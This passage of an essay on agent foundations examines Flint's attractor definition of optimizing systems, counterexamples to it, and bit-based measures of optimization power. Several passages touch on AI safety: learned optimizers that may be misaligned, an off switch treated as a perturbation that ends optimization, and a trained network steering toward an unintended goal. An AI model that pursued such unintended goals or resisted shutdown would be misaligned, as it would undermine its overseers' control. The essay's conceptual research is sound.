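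Flint's own code uses a step size of 0.001, for which the limit is about 22.4. A smaller step size widens the basin, but no fixed step size makes it include every number. Smaller steps also slow the program down. Near the answer, a step size of 0.05 removes four fifths of the remaining error per iteration, while a step size of 0.001 removes 1.6 per cent.

None of this stops the program from being an optimizing system, since a basin from 0 to 2.65 is still far larger than a single number, but it does affect what the program's target is. Someone who started the program at 1 and nudged the estimate a little would conclude that the target was 1.4142. They would have no evidence against describing the target as any number whose square is 2. If they overwrote the estimate with −1, the program would reach −1.4142, which misses the first target but hits the second. But this experiment does not identify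 the true target unless there is some reason to treat one description as the right one, and Flint's definition lets the analyst use either, each with its own basin.

### Flint's verdicts

A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimizing system under Flint's definition, despite Nagel's worry about such cases. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. He imagines adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target set and the ball's possible starting positions stay the same, but if someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint says the ball with the robot is a stronger optimizing system than the ball alone because it withstands more kinds of perturbation.

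Billiard balls moving on a table are not an optimizing system under Flint's definition. If someone moves one ball, later collisions change and the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so Flint concludes that the table is not robust to any perturbation. This assumes that the outcome of interest is where the balls stop. If it were only that they stop, the table would be robust, because they stop whatever anyone does to them.

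Flint says a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system because it does not return to its old orbit after a push. But he later uses one as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in which a system repeats a loop of states. This conflicts with his first claim, because a system pushed slightly off a limit cycle would return to it.

Flint's most detailed example is a tree in a sealed region of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The basin includes every configuration that contains a viable tree, from a buried seed to a full-grown tree, and the target set includes every configuration in which the tree has reached its full size. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but does not stop it from growing to full size. Even if someone cuts it down at the base, Flint says, it will sprout a new trunk. To show that the target set is small, he compares it with all the ways of arranging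 the same atoms, most of which are a shapeless gas. But his definition requires comparing it with the basin, where every configuration already contains a viable tree, and the target set makes up a larger share of the basin than of all possible arrangements.

The bottle cap does not meet the definition because the basin and the target set are the same set, the configurations in which the water is inside the bottle. If a water molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. Flint regards this as the same failure, because if escaped molecules tended to return, the basin would include states with water outside the bottle and would be larger than the target set.

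In the liver example, the whole system is a person trying to make money, together with the economy around them. The basin is the set of configurations in which the person is healthy and has that goal, and the target set is those in which their bank balance is high. Flint notes that there is no highest balance, so the system has a direction but no final state. It is an optimizing system because the person can overcome many obstacles to earning money. The system cannot work without the liver, but Flint says there is no general answer to whether such a part is the one doing the optimizing.

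Filan was not satisfied with this. He replied that a liver does seem to be an optimizer, because it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep conditions in the body stable. But he had been asking whether it optimizes for income, and he thought it plainly did not. Testing how the liver responds to perturbations, and not just how the whole person does, can support his view. A liver responds to a toxin in the blood by breaking it down. If its owner loses a job, the liver keeps working as before, while the person looks for new work. Flint's definition does not supply this test, because it concerns whole systems and has no rule for assigning a target to a part.

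Flint classes face-recognition software that passes an image once through a neural network as an AI system but not an optimizing system. He treats optimizing systems as a narrower class than AI services, and goal-directed agents, such as a robot that moves a ball to a particular place, as a narrower class still. The tree is his example of an optimizing system that is not an agent.

The process of training such a network, however, may well be an optimizing system. It works like the square-root program, with the network's weights in place of x, and its target set would consist of weights that produce few errors. To find out whether the finished network steers anything, an analyst has to treat the network and the surroundings it acts on as a new system, and look for a new basin and target set.

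### Robustness, duality and retargetability

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint proposes three ways to measure an optimizing system. One is robustness, which is the number of dimensions along which the system can absorb a perturbation and the size of the perturbation it can absorb along each. The square-root program is robust to changes of up to a few units in its estimate, but less robust to changes in its step size. By Hofmann's analysis, the estimate settles at a root only if the step size is below 0.125. At 0.15, the estimate can end up alternating forever between about 1.03 and 1.61.

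Two systems cannot always be ranked by robustness. Adding the robot to the ball in the valley makes the system more robust to changes in the valley, such as barriers, but less robust to microscopic changes. Flint points out that flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it, whereas almost no microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Calling the system with the robot more robust overall means giving more weight to changes in the valley.

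Flint uses this unevenness in his second measure, duality, which is the extent to which one can separate an engine of optimization from the object it works on. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the engine and the vase is the object. Someone can usually move the vase without preventing the robot from finishing the job, but small changes inside the robot may stop it. The square-root program is also dualistic, with its code as the engine and its estimate as the object. An engine's fragility suggests duality but isn't required for it, since a robot with a backup copy of its software could survive damage to the original and still be separate from the vase.

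The tree has hardly any duality. Natural selection is not its engine, because it explains how such trees came to exist and is not part of the sealed region that makes this one grow. DNA is a better candidate for the engine, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and small changes to it can be disabling. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the roots and leaves that supply the cell.

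Retargetability, the third measure, is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. If the slope calculation in the square-root program subtracts 3 from x² instead of 2, the program finds the square root of three and still recovers from perturbations. A few changes to a robot's memory might make it take the vase to another room. Generally, no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. Flint places the tree in between because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once.

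Of the three measures, retargetability comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by having a goal. It distinguishes a thermostat from a marble in a bowl. Both systems return to their target after a push, but a slight turn of the thermostat's dial changes the temperature at which the room settles. Flint suggests that this kind of change may point towards a concept like that of an agent. He also thinks that people who could find such changes could use them to match a system's target to their own goals.

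Redirecting a system by changing one of its parts does not always reveal where its goal is stored, though. If someone alters a thermostat's thermometer to read 3 degrees too low, the room will settle 3 degrees warmer, just as if they had turned up the dial. Similarly, if an investigator redirects a trained network by altering one of its parts, that part might represent either the network's goal or the state of the world.

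### Which part is the optimizer?

Flint thinks people should stop treating "optimizer" as a basic concept. He thinks the question "Is the liver an optimizer?" is flawed because it presupposes that a single part is responsible for what the whole system does. It is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, or saying that a car's fuel pump does the travelling because the car won't go without it. He was influenced by work on embedded agency by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who showed that theories of agents run into problems when they treat an agent as separate from the world it is made of.

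Flint's proposal avoids some pointless disputes, but it applies to whole systems, and Filan needed a way to judge a single component. A developer releases a network rather than a whole system in Flint's sense, and other people then connect it to tools, instructions and surroundings that the developer never saw. The network may belong to an optimizing system in one setting and not in another. Even if we know that the whole system steers towards some outcome, we still don't know how much of the steering comes from the network and how much from the people and software around it.

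Filan holds that whether something is optimizing depends on its mechanism. He regards gradient methods as optimization algorithms because he can see from how they work that each step improves the score a little. He argues that ideally one could settle the question by reading the code, since much of the point of a definition is to avoid having to run a dangerous system to find out. He also rejects the idea that "optimizer" is just a label for things people cannot yet predict in mechanical terms, because a simple optimization algorithm is still an optimization algorithm even to someone who understands it completely.

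The square-root program shows both the appeal of this view and a difficulty with it. Hofmann's formula gives the limits of the program's basin without running it, so for a system this simple, its mechanism is enough to determine whether it meets Flint's definition. But a test that required improvement at every step would wrongly reject some versions of the program. Hofmann proves that the score improves at every step throughout the basin only if a is at most about 0.83, which corresponds to a step size of about 0.104. With step sizes between that and 0.125, the program still converges to a square root of two, but its score can get worse on the way. With a step size of 0.12, for example, an estimate of 1.75 moves to about 0.86, and the score, which the program is supposed to minimize, rises from 1.13 to 1.60.

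Filan later wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a definition that handled his examples and also referred to a system's mechanism. *Defining optimization*, a reference page by a group working on agent foundations, likewise states that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. The page also calls for practical methods of detection, because even an exact definition might not let anyone work out whether a given system satisfies it. A page of algebra is enough to check the square-root program, but nobody knows how to do the same for a network with billions of weights.

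## Cases that the attractor definition gets wrong, and proposed repairs

Readers of Flint's essay soon found systems that met his definition but didn't seem to optimize anything, and others that plainly optimized something but didn't meet it. Learning that a trained network meets the definition tells us little if nearly everything does, and a network that doesn't meet it may still have a goal if some capable agents don't meet it either.

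### Metal bars, black holes and a variable set to zero

If someone heats one end of a metal bar and takes the flame away, the temperature evens out along the bar. The basin contains every distribution of heat that leaves the bar solid, and the target set contains only the even ones. Warming another spot during this process delays the result but doesn't prevent it, so the bar counts as an optimizing system under the definition. Like the ball in the valley, it also withstands small damage better than a robot does, since a bar with a chipped corner still conducts heat.

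Added heat raises the bar's final temperature, which rules out targets like "35 degrees throughout". But the bar still reaches a uniform temperature, and Flint's definition lets the analyst choose that as the target. Software may have similar incidental regularities. For example, the average size of a network's weights might settle into a narrow range during training and return there after a disturbance. An investigator who looked for such quantities could find many stable targets that nobody would call goals.

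Flint accepts that, by his definition, a galaxy with a big black hole in the middle is an optimizing system if the black hole eventually swallows the rest. (This does not always happen, since stars can orbit a black hole much as planets orbit the sun.) He compares this to a ball rolling downhill, because the black hole does not respond meaningfully to obstacles, and concludes that his definition is not yet a good account of agency. A spreading infection and self-reinforcing climate warming also count as optimizing systems, although protecting people from either is very different from protecting them from an AI system.

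A program that just sets a variable to zero over and over also meets the definition. How strong an optimizer it appears to be depends on the size chosen for the variable. A one-byte variable has 256 possible values, so the target is 1/256 of the basin. An eight-byte variable has about 18 quintillion, so the target is a far smaller fraction, though the program's task is no harder.

### Enlarging the basin with dummy dials

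The same trick works on a system that does nothing at all. Suppose a stone sits at either the left or the right end of a shelf and stays where it is. The basin and the target set are both {left, right}, so the stone is not an optimizing system. Now suppose the analyst describes the stone together with a dial, numbered 0 to 9, that springs back to 0 at every step:

(place, dial) → (place, 0).

The system has 20 possible states, and after one step it is always in either (left, 0) or (right, 0). Adding more dials can make the basin arbitrarily large.

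| Number of dials | States in the basin | States in the target set | Target set as a share of the basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | all of it |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 2,000,000 | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The enlarged system also withstands disturbances. If someone turns all the dials and moves the stone to the other end of the shelf, the system returns to its target set in one step. Anyone who measures optimization by how small the target set is compared with the basin would have to call the stone with six dials a fairly strong optimizer.

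Flint would presumably reply that the analyst must describe the actual arrangement of atoms and may not invent dials. But real systems have many parts that behave like the dials. A tap on the shelf makes the stone vibrate, and the vibration dies away. A computer may clear a block of scratch memory on every cycle. To leave these parts out, the analyst must judge which features of the system matter.

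Describing every atom of a closed system, as Flint requires, also conflicts with his requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin. In classical mechanics, a set of exact states of a closed system keeps the same volume in the state space as the system evolves (Liouville's theorem). If every state in the basin ended up in the target set, the target set would therefore have to be at least as large as the basin. A ball can settle at the bottom of a valley only because its energy passes into the molecules of the ground as heat, and the attractor appears only when the analyst leaves those molecules out of the description.

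Flint argued that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system because its final condition includes nearly all possible arrangements of atoms. In a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores, mushrooms grow and release heat, and by the second law of thermodynamics the later conditions correspond to more arrangements of atoms than the earlier ones. By Flint's reasoning, the growing mushrooms would be an extremely weak optimizing system too. Flint's suggestion of an outside power source helps, since an open system can get rid of heat, but it drops the requirement that the system be closed.

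Counting coarser states can reverse the conclusion about whether a system is an optimizer. Shaking a tray of 100 coins hard enough will nearly always leave between 40 and 60 heads, whatever the starting arrangement. That range covers about a fifth of the 101 possible numbers of heads, but about 96 per cent of the possible arrangements. Likewise, the universe looks like an extremely weak optimizer if we count arrangements of particles, but an extremely powerful one if we count large-scale conditions, because the uniform thin gas it tends toward is only one such condition.

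### Solvers, speeders and guards

Other cases show that the definition is too narrow. A program can find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 10 by setting the slope, 2x − 6, equal to zero and solving for x, which gives 3. The program solves an optimization problem, but it has no starting estimate or series of improving estimates to disturb. If someone overwrites its answer with 7, the answer stays 7. The problem is defined without reference to time, so it would be strange to count a program as optimizing only if it approaches the answer gradually.

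A defender of the definition can argue that the solver has a trajectory, because the computer moves from a physical starting state to one that contains the answer. That doesn't show that it recovers from disturbance. Running the solver in a loop adds recovery, since a wrong answer then lasts only until the next pass, but it also makes the solver behave exactly like a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 3. Their outputs differ only when the problem changes. Given x² − 8x + 10, the solver writes 4 and the other program still writes 3. The solver's answer matches the problem across a range of problems, which is closer to Sommerhoff's directive correlation than to an attractor.

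Many programs combine iterative search with direct calculation. For example, a program could find the larger root of x² − 2x − 1 = 0, which is 1 + √2, by using gradient descent to find √2 and then adding 1. If someone overwrites the estimate during the descent, the program recovers, but if they overwrite the final sum, it does not. Perturbing the program would therefore reveal a process that aims at √2, even though the program as a whole is meant to find 1 + √2. An AI system that splits a task into parts and searches for a solution to each could have the same structure, and the targets of the parts need not reveal the target of the whole.

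An agent that wants to go as fast as possible is a different problem for the definition, because it has no final state. Flint concedes that a target set cannot represent a direction without a destination. One could put every speed above 100 kilometres an hour in the target set. The agent would then count as optimizing, since it would get back above 100 after something slowed it down. But it would also count with a threshold of 200, if it can go that fast, and neither threshold is its goal.

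The last case is a guard machine whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which stops acting once anyone moves a piece. Its target set and basin are the same, so the rule that excludes Filan's bottle cap also excludes the guard. The guard prevents disturbances instead of correcting them. The definition can accommodate it if the analyst includes threats in the state, such as a cat walking towards the board. The system then moves from a larger set of states, where the position is intact and a cat is somewhere in the room, to a smaller set, where the position is intact and the cat is outside. In a room that no cat ever enters, the guard would look as idle as the stone on the shelf, and an observer would have to introduce a cat to see it act.

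### When "despite perturbations" adds something

The objection that Flint's second condition is redundant holds for a single push to the state. The first condition already implies that the system will head for the target set if the push leaves it inside the basin, and it won't if the push takes it outside. The second condition adds something when the push changes the rules or the machinery and the analyst's description of the state includes neither.

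Suppose a house loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, which is at 0 degrees. A constant 2-kilowatt electric heater will bring the house to 20 degrees from any starting temperature, because at 20 degrees the house also loses 2 kilowatts. A 5-kilowatt furnace with an on-off thermostat set to 20 will hold the house near the same temperature. If temperature is the only variable, the two systems have practically the same target and basin, and both recover after someone briefly opens a window. But if removing insulation doubles the heat loss per degree, the house with the constant heater settles at 10 degrees, while the thermostat runs its furnace for longer and keeps the house near 20.

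The ranking reverses when the perturbation damages the machinery. If the thermostat's sensor sticks at 15 degrees, the furnace never switches off and the original house heats up to 50. The fixed heater can't fail this way because it has no sensor.

Treating the rate of heat loss as part of the state makes the second condition redundant again. For a target of 20 degrees, the fixed heater's basin then contains only houses that lose 0.1 kilowatts per degree, while the thermostat's contains houses that lose anything up to 0.25. So whether the condition or the size of the basin expresses these facts depends on how much the analyst includes in the state.

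Repeated disturbances are another exception, because a basin describes what happens after a disturbance ends. The idealized thermostat recovers from any single loss of heat, but a steady draught keeps its room from ever reaching the target.

Changes to the rules also bear on the complaint that Flint's definition ignores learning. According to this complaint, an agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A ball rolls to the bottom of whatever valley it is in, but if the way down changed to lead over a wall, the ball could not discover this. To withstand many changes to the rules, a system might have to learn which rules were in force. But Flint requires robustness to only one kind of perturbation, so a system can meet his definition without learning anything.

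The size of a perturbation is also hard to judge. Pressing an AI system's off switch is a tiny physical change that ends the optimization. An analyst may want to exclude this perturbation because it disables the part of the system that does the steering, but that requires identifying that part, and Flint deliberately left this out of the definition.

### Orderings, simplicity and deadlines

One repair replaces the target set with an ordering of states. Dovetail, the agent-foundations group that also produced *Defining optimization*, defines an optimizing system in *Optimization* as one whose trajectory moves up a given ordering. The agent that wants to go ever faster fits this definition because it moves up an ordering by speed, without needing a final state. An ordering also allows formulas for how strongly a system optimizes. But the definition no longer requires recovery from disturbance.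 Dovetail uses robustness and retargetability only as additional measures for systems that contain an optimizer, meaning a specific region that the optimization can be attributed to.

Someone also has to choose the ordering of states, and almost any system climbs some ordering. If a system has finitely many states and never returns to one it has left, its states can be listed so that each comes before its successor. Every trajectory then climbs the list until it stops, from any start and after any push. Only a system that stays still or goes round in a loop fails to climb, because a state in a loop would have to rank above itself. Even a natural ordering can count too many systems as optimizers. Billiard balls, which Flint excluded, always climb an ordering by how little kinetic energy they have left, even after one of them is moved to another spot.

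Requiring the ordering or target set to have a short description would exclude contrived choices. Target sets need this condition as much as orderings do. Without it, an analyst could list every orbit that a disturbed satellite might enter and call the list its target. Flint thought a simplicity condition might be acceptable but had doubts about it. The condition does not exclude the metal bar, since "the same temperature throughout" is a very short description. A constant ordering, which ranks all states equally, is simpler still, so the condition must be combined with a requirement that the system moves towards a few of its many possible states.

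Simplicity also depends on the language of the description. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the same output differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them. That amount could easily exceed the difference in length between "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner", so the condition may not determine which of these goals a simulated mouse has. Simplicity is more useful for choosing the state space. The dummy dials do not help to predict where the stone will be, so the simplest adequate description leaves them out. But simplicity does not help with the variable that the program keeps setting to zero, because all of that variable's bits are a real part of the program's state.

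Flint's proposal to judge a system only up to some time T is easier to defend. *Defining optimization* supports it with the example of ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over the whole state space. Such a system can't stay in a small target set forever, so optimization has to be a temporary property of a trajectory.

The choice of the deadline T can change the target. If someone nudges a satellite in low orbit, it will still be in a slightly different orbit a day later, so Flint is right that it does not return to its original orbit. But drag from the thin upper atmosphere will bring it down after enough years. With a long deadline, the satellite is therefore an optimizing system whose target is wreckage on the Earth's surface, which it reaches from a wide range of orbits. If it has thrusters that hold it in orbit, the orbit is the target and drag is a disturbance for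 as long as the fuel lasts.

### Accepting weak optimizers

The Dovetail group accepts the unwanted cases. *Defining optimization* grants that attractors are optimizers and describes agents as the more interesting class. Flint takes a similar view of the black hole. This position is consistent, and it avoids the trouble Nagel and his critics had when they tried to exclude the pendulum with a condition on causes. But a definition that includes the metal bar cannot by itself identify the networks that people worry about. A scale of robustness would not necessarily rank the bar below the robot either, because the bar withstands more kinds of microscopic damage.

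One way to distinguish the interesting cases is to judge an object by what it adds to its surroundings. Let a task consist of an environment and a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that target, and it is more general the more tasks it can solve and the more varied they are. A carpenter can solve far more tasks than a black hole, which can solve very few. This also gives Filan the way of assessing a single component that he wanted. However, it may credit a component with work done elsewhere in the system. An office with a new accounting program may reliably arrive at correct accounts even though the bookkeeper does most of the steering. Checking for this would require changing how the bookkeeper behaves and seeing whether the accounts still come out right.

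### Selection and control

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "optimization" for two activities. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of space. A selection process, such as a program that searches for good network weights, can try any possibility, get its score and try another, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows one path and cannot undo a move. Its target is small only compared with paths it might have taken but did not.

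According to Demski, measuring a selection process is fairly objective, because the options and scores are explicit and one can compare the output with a random choice. To measure a controller, someone has to decide what else could have happened, what would count as no optimization, and often what the controller's goal is.

Flint's definition fits controllers best. A program that checks 100 candidates in turn and records the best one so far with its score is a clear case of selection. But if someone overwrites the record with a poor candidate and a falsely high score that no later candidate can beat, the program will return the poor one. The square-root program recovers from similar tampering because it calculates each step afresh from its current estimate. Whether a search recovers from tampering depends on how it keeps its records and has little to do with how well it finds the best candidate.

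The distinction also helps with the algebraic solver. Demski observes that a search turns into control as checking each candidate takes more resources, because it must eventually commit to one answer without testing any. The solver also has to commit to its first answer untested, and it uses the formula much as a missile uses its sensor readings.

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well by an explicit objective. He thought this excluded too much. A plant has no apparent explicit objective, yet it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, and he thought a trained system that steered outcomes powerfully without internal search could still be severely misaligned. A chess program, by contrast, is a controller that contains a search, since it must play each game well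 and examines many moves to do so. Demski was ultimately unsure whether he had distinguished two kinds of object or two ways of analysing the same object. Either way, a network that recovers from disturbances controls something, but it may or may not do so by searching.

### Does everything depend on the frame?

In the cases of the dummy dials, the coins and the satellite, the verdict seems to depend on the analyst's choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They adapt a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues under which a system has agency if it meets four conditions, and argue that each condition depends on a further choice. They call the set of choices a reference frame.

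First, an agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world depending on how they use it. In a learning program built on a neural network, one can draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and this choice changes some important properties, including which policy is best.

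Second, an agent must be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. One way to make the condition exact is with a causal model, which represents a system by variables that influence one another. But whether the same system contains an agent can then depend on which variables the model uses.

The third condition is a goal. Abel and colleagues argue that one can interpret any system with outputs as having one. For example, one can say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They cite a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome makes every course of action equally good, so it is consistent with anything a system does. Ruling out such interpretations takes an extra principle,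 such as a preference for simple rewards, or the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether it is useful to describe the system as having goals.

Finally, an agent must adapt what it does to what it observes. A fixed policy that turns left at red squares and right at blue ones is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the analyst regards it as one unchanging rule. Abel and colleagues conclude that since agency requires all of these conditions, any measurement of it must be relative to a frame.

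Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They also move quickly from "relative" to "arbitrary". Speed is relative to a frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting it between frames, and nobody has such rules for agency. Even if a thermostat counts as an agent in one frame and not in another, one frame may still be better for predicting what the thermostat will do. They themselves mention predictive power as a possible basis for choosing between frames.

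The third step is weaker against Flint's definition than it looks. A reward of zero everywhere corresponds to a target set that contains every state, which the definition already excludes. We can test whether a rock has the goal of rolling downhill by putting a wall in its way. Abel and colleagues allow for this when they say that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention". Disturbing a system is an intervention, and it can rule out some of the goals that fit the system's ordinary behaviour.

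An analyst still has to fix a boundary, a state space, a target set, a range of disturbances and a deadline before asking whether a system is an optimizing system. Once these are fixed, the answer is a fact that an experiment can check. Some facts also stay the same when the description changes. Adding dummy dials to the description of a house changes the size of the basin, but not whether the house returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. Frame-dependence therefore rules out unqualified claims that a system is an optimizer, or optimizes to a certain degree, but not the narrower claim that a system returns to a particular target after particular disturbances.

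That narrower claim can be enough to predict important behaviour in a trained network. When someone moves the cheese, any description that records the positions of the simulated mouse and the cheese will lead to the same answer about where the mouse goes. A description that records only how much reward the mouse collects would show that it failed in the new maze, but not that it had gone to the corner.

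## Formulas for how strongly a system optimizes

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. The formulas proposed for measuring it fall roughly into those that score how good the outcome was and those that score how well the system copes with disturbance. A system can score well on one kind of formula and badly on the other.

### Counting bits

Yudkowsky set out his measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes, then find the share of them that are at least as good as the one the process achieved. The score is

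bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

The best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, because only 1/1,024 of the outcomes are at least as good and 1,024 is 2^10. The second best of eight scores 2 bits, because 2/8 of the outcomes are at least as good. Each halving of this share adds one bit. If some outcomes are likelier than others, one can replace the share with the probability of doing at least this well without the optimizer. In an example from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a messy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without a robot, so a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits.

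The score depends only on the outcome. Suppose a room could end up in any of 1,024 equally likely temperature bands, and the thermostat and the timer each bring it to the best one. Both score 10 bits, although only the thermostat would have kept the room at that temperature with a window open. The score would reflect this difference only if someone opened the window and scored the new outcome.

Yudkowsky's formula does not include perturbation, but he used perturbation to explain when a system is worth describing as an optimizer. He thought it was worthwhile when someone who perturbs the system cannot predict its intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. A coin that always lands heads does not need to be described this way, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete description.

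The formula also requires a ranking of outcomes, which an analyst can't look up for an unfamiliar system. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if the analyst ranks that exact sequence first. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that the description of what a mind wants and how powerful it is shorten the total description of what happens. Naming one sequence out of 2^30 takes 30 bits, so positing a mind that wants that sequence doesn't shorten the description. This requirement is stricter than asking for a simple target set, because it weighs the bits needed to state the target against the improvement in prediction.

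### Rare, difficult or valuable

Stuart Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is. An AI system's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's, yet only slightly better. A reader replied that in such cases the problem leaves little to gain. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

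Bits don't measure difficulty either. Another reader compared subtraction with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. For some instances of the two problems, a random guess has the same chance of success. A pocket calculator doing the subtraction would then score as highly as a machine that could solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

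*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) measures the value of an AI agent's components in bits. A component that raises the chance of success from 2^−100 to 2^−10 is worth 90 bits, even though the agent still fails 1,023 times out of 1,024. This helps engineers detect early progress that would be invisible on a chart of success rates. In one of the paper's tasks, repairs guided by a checking program raised the success rate from 68 to 98 per cent. That is worth about half a bit by the same arithmetic, but the code length that the paper uses as its measure fell by about 375 bits per sequence. The paper therefore adds up bits only within one task and protocol, with components added in a fixed order.

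A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include this by using utilities, numbers that represent how much an agent values each outcome. The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so they should not affect the score. One candidate formula measures utility from the worst outcome and computes the fraction of the expected utility under the default that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best one accounts for 3/6 of the total, so it scores −log₂(3/6) = 1 bit. But this score can depend on outcomes that cannot happen. Adding a catastrophe worth −1,000 with zero probability changes the fraction to 1,003/4,006 and raises the score to about 2 bits.

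John Wentworth's approach gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2^u, where u is its utility. An outcome worth 3 more units than another then takes 3 fewer bits to encode, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected code length. But expressing the same preferences in units half the size turns the 3 bits into 6. The article gives no measure that uses utilities and avoids both problems.

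### Bits along a trajectory

Alex Altair, an agent-foundations researcher, adapted Yudkowsky's measure to dynamical systems. Take an ordering of the states and a probability for each, and let p_x be the total probability of all states ranked at least as high as x. Then

absolute optimization of x = log₂(1/p_x), and

relative optimization from x to y = log₂(p_x/p_y).

With three coins, ordered by the number of heads, one head scores 0.19 bits, two heads 1 bit and three heads 3 bits. Turning a second coin to heads therefore adds 0.81 bits, and turning the third adds 2 bits. Turning a coin back to tails gives a negative score. Altair also proposed dividing relative optimization by the time taken, as physicists divide energy by time to get power.

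Some systems move up an ordering by default, so Altair defined counterfactual optimization as the relative optimization from one starting state minus the average over a set of starting states. The score depends on which set is chosen. In Filan's bottle cap example, the capped bottle gets credit for keeping more water than average if the set includes arrangements of the same matter without a cap, but not if every state in the set has one. Because the formula subtracts the average, the scores over the whole set always average zero. A system that improved by the same amount from every start would therefore score zero from all of them, though it might be the kind of system Flint had in mind.

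To measure robustness, Altair considered how sharply the result changes when one variable in the starting state changes. But a particle's position and momentum have different units, so it is unclear how to compare them. Altair preferred to put a probability distribution over starting states and look at the resulting distribution of optimization, including its average and spread. This comes closer to Flint's idea than a single score does, because a system that does well from one start and badly from nearby ones will have a wide spread.

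*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that the analyst still has to choose a deadline and a reference distribution or reference agent for comparison. Requiring the state to improve at every step would remove the need for a deadline, but it would exclude an agent that accepts a setback for a later gain.

An ordering of states also cannot rank gambles by itself. Suppose agent A reaches the best of four states half the time and the third best otherwise, while agent B reaches the second best 99 per cent of the time and the worst 1 per cent. Averaging Altair's bits ranks the agents, but the ranking depends on the default distribution. If the four states are equally likely by default, A averages 1.21 bits and B 0.99. If the agents and the order of the states stay the same but the default probabilities, from best to worst, are 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25, A averages 0.87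 bits and B still averages 0.99.

### Where the default comes from

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a critic objected that these scores depend on the observer. Someone who understood the tidying robot perfectly would not be surprised by the tidy room, so the robot would seem to stop being an optimizer for them. The reply was that the default describes the room without the robot, so learning more about the robot doesn't change it. Becoming surer that the room would have stayed messy raises the score. One can also avoid talking about beliefs by comparing the same messy room with and without the robot in a controlled experiment.

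That experiment is sound, but it brings back the comparison Filan criticized, so his liver would be credited with a great many bits of optimization for his wealth.

Another approach measures how much a system narrows the range of possible states. If a room's starting error could lie anywhere in a 10-degree range, the thermostat with k = 0.1 shrinks that range to about 3.5 degrees in ten steps, which removes log₂(10/3.5), or about 1.5 bits, of uncertainty. The timer shifts the range without shrinking it, so it removes no uncertainty. Unlike Yudkowsky's score, this measure distinguishes the two devices without a mid-course disturbance, because the range of starting states already provides the variation that a disturbance would introduce.

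Such a reduction in uncertainty is a reduction in entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total entropy of an isolated system to fall. Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* explains how an agent can still reduce the entropy of one part of the world. The agent can release waste heat, or it can measure that part and store the results, which fills up its memory. If it already has information about that part, it can use the information to order it without raising entropy elsewhere.

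The usual definition of entropy depends on a probability distribution, and so possibly on an observer. Daniel C prefers algorithmic entropy, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the state, and argues that it is an objective property of the state once the level of detail is fixed and that the choice of computer matters little for realistic machines. However, no general procedure can find the shortest program. Algorithmic entropy also measures order without regard to any target. "10 degrees throughout" is about as short as "20 degrees throughout", so a room at the wrong temperature would look about as well optimized as one at the right temperature.

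### Freezing the thermostat

J. Bostock's differential measure compares how much of a small disturbance remains when the optimizer works normally with how much remains when the optimizer's output is frozen. It doesn't need a ranking of outcomes.

Bostock's example is a thermostat that responds one step late:

T_t = R_(t−1) − d

R_t = R_(t−1) − k·T_(t−1)

Here R is the room temperature, d is the desired temperature, and T is the thermostat's reading of how far R is above d. Bostock starts the room at 35 degrees with d = 25 and k = 0.01, then repeats the run in two ways with the room 0.001 degrees warmer at the start. In the live run, the thermostat reacts to the extra warmth. In the frozen run, it uses the readings from the undisturbed run, so it doesn't react.

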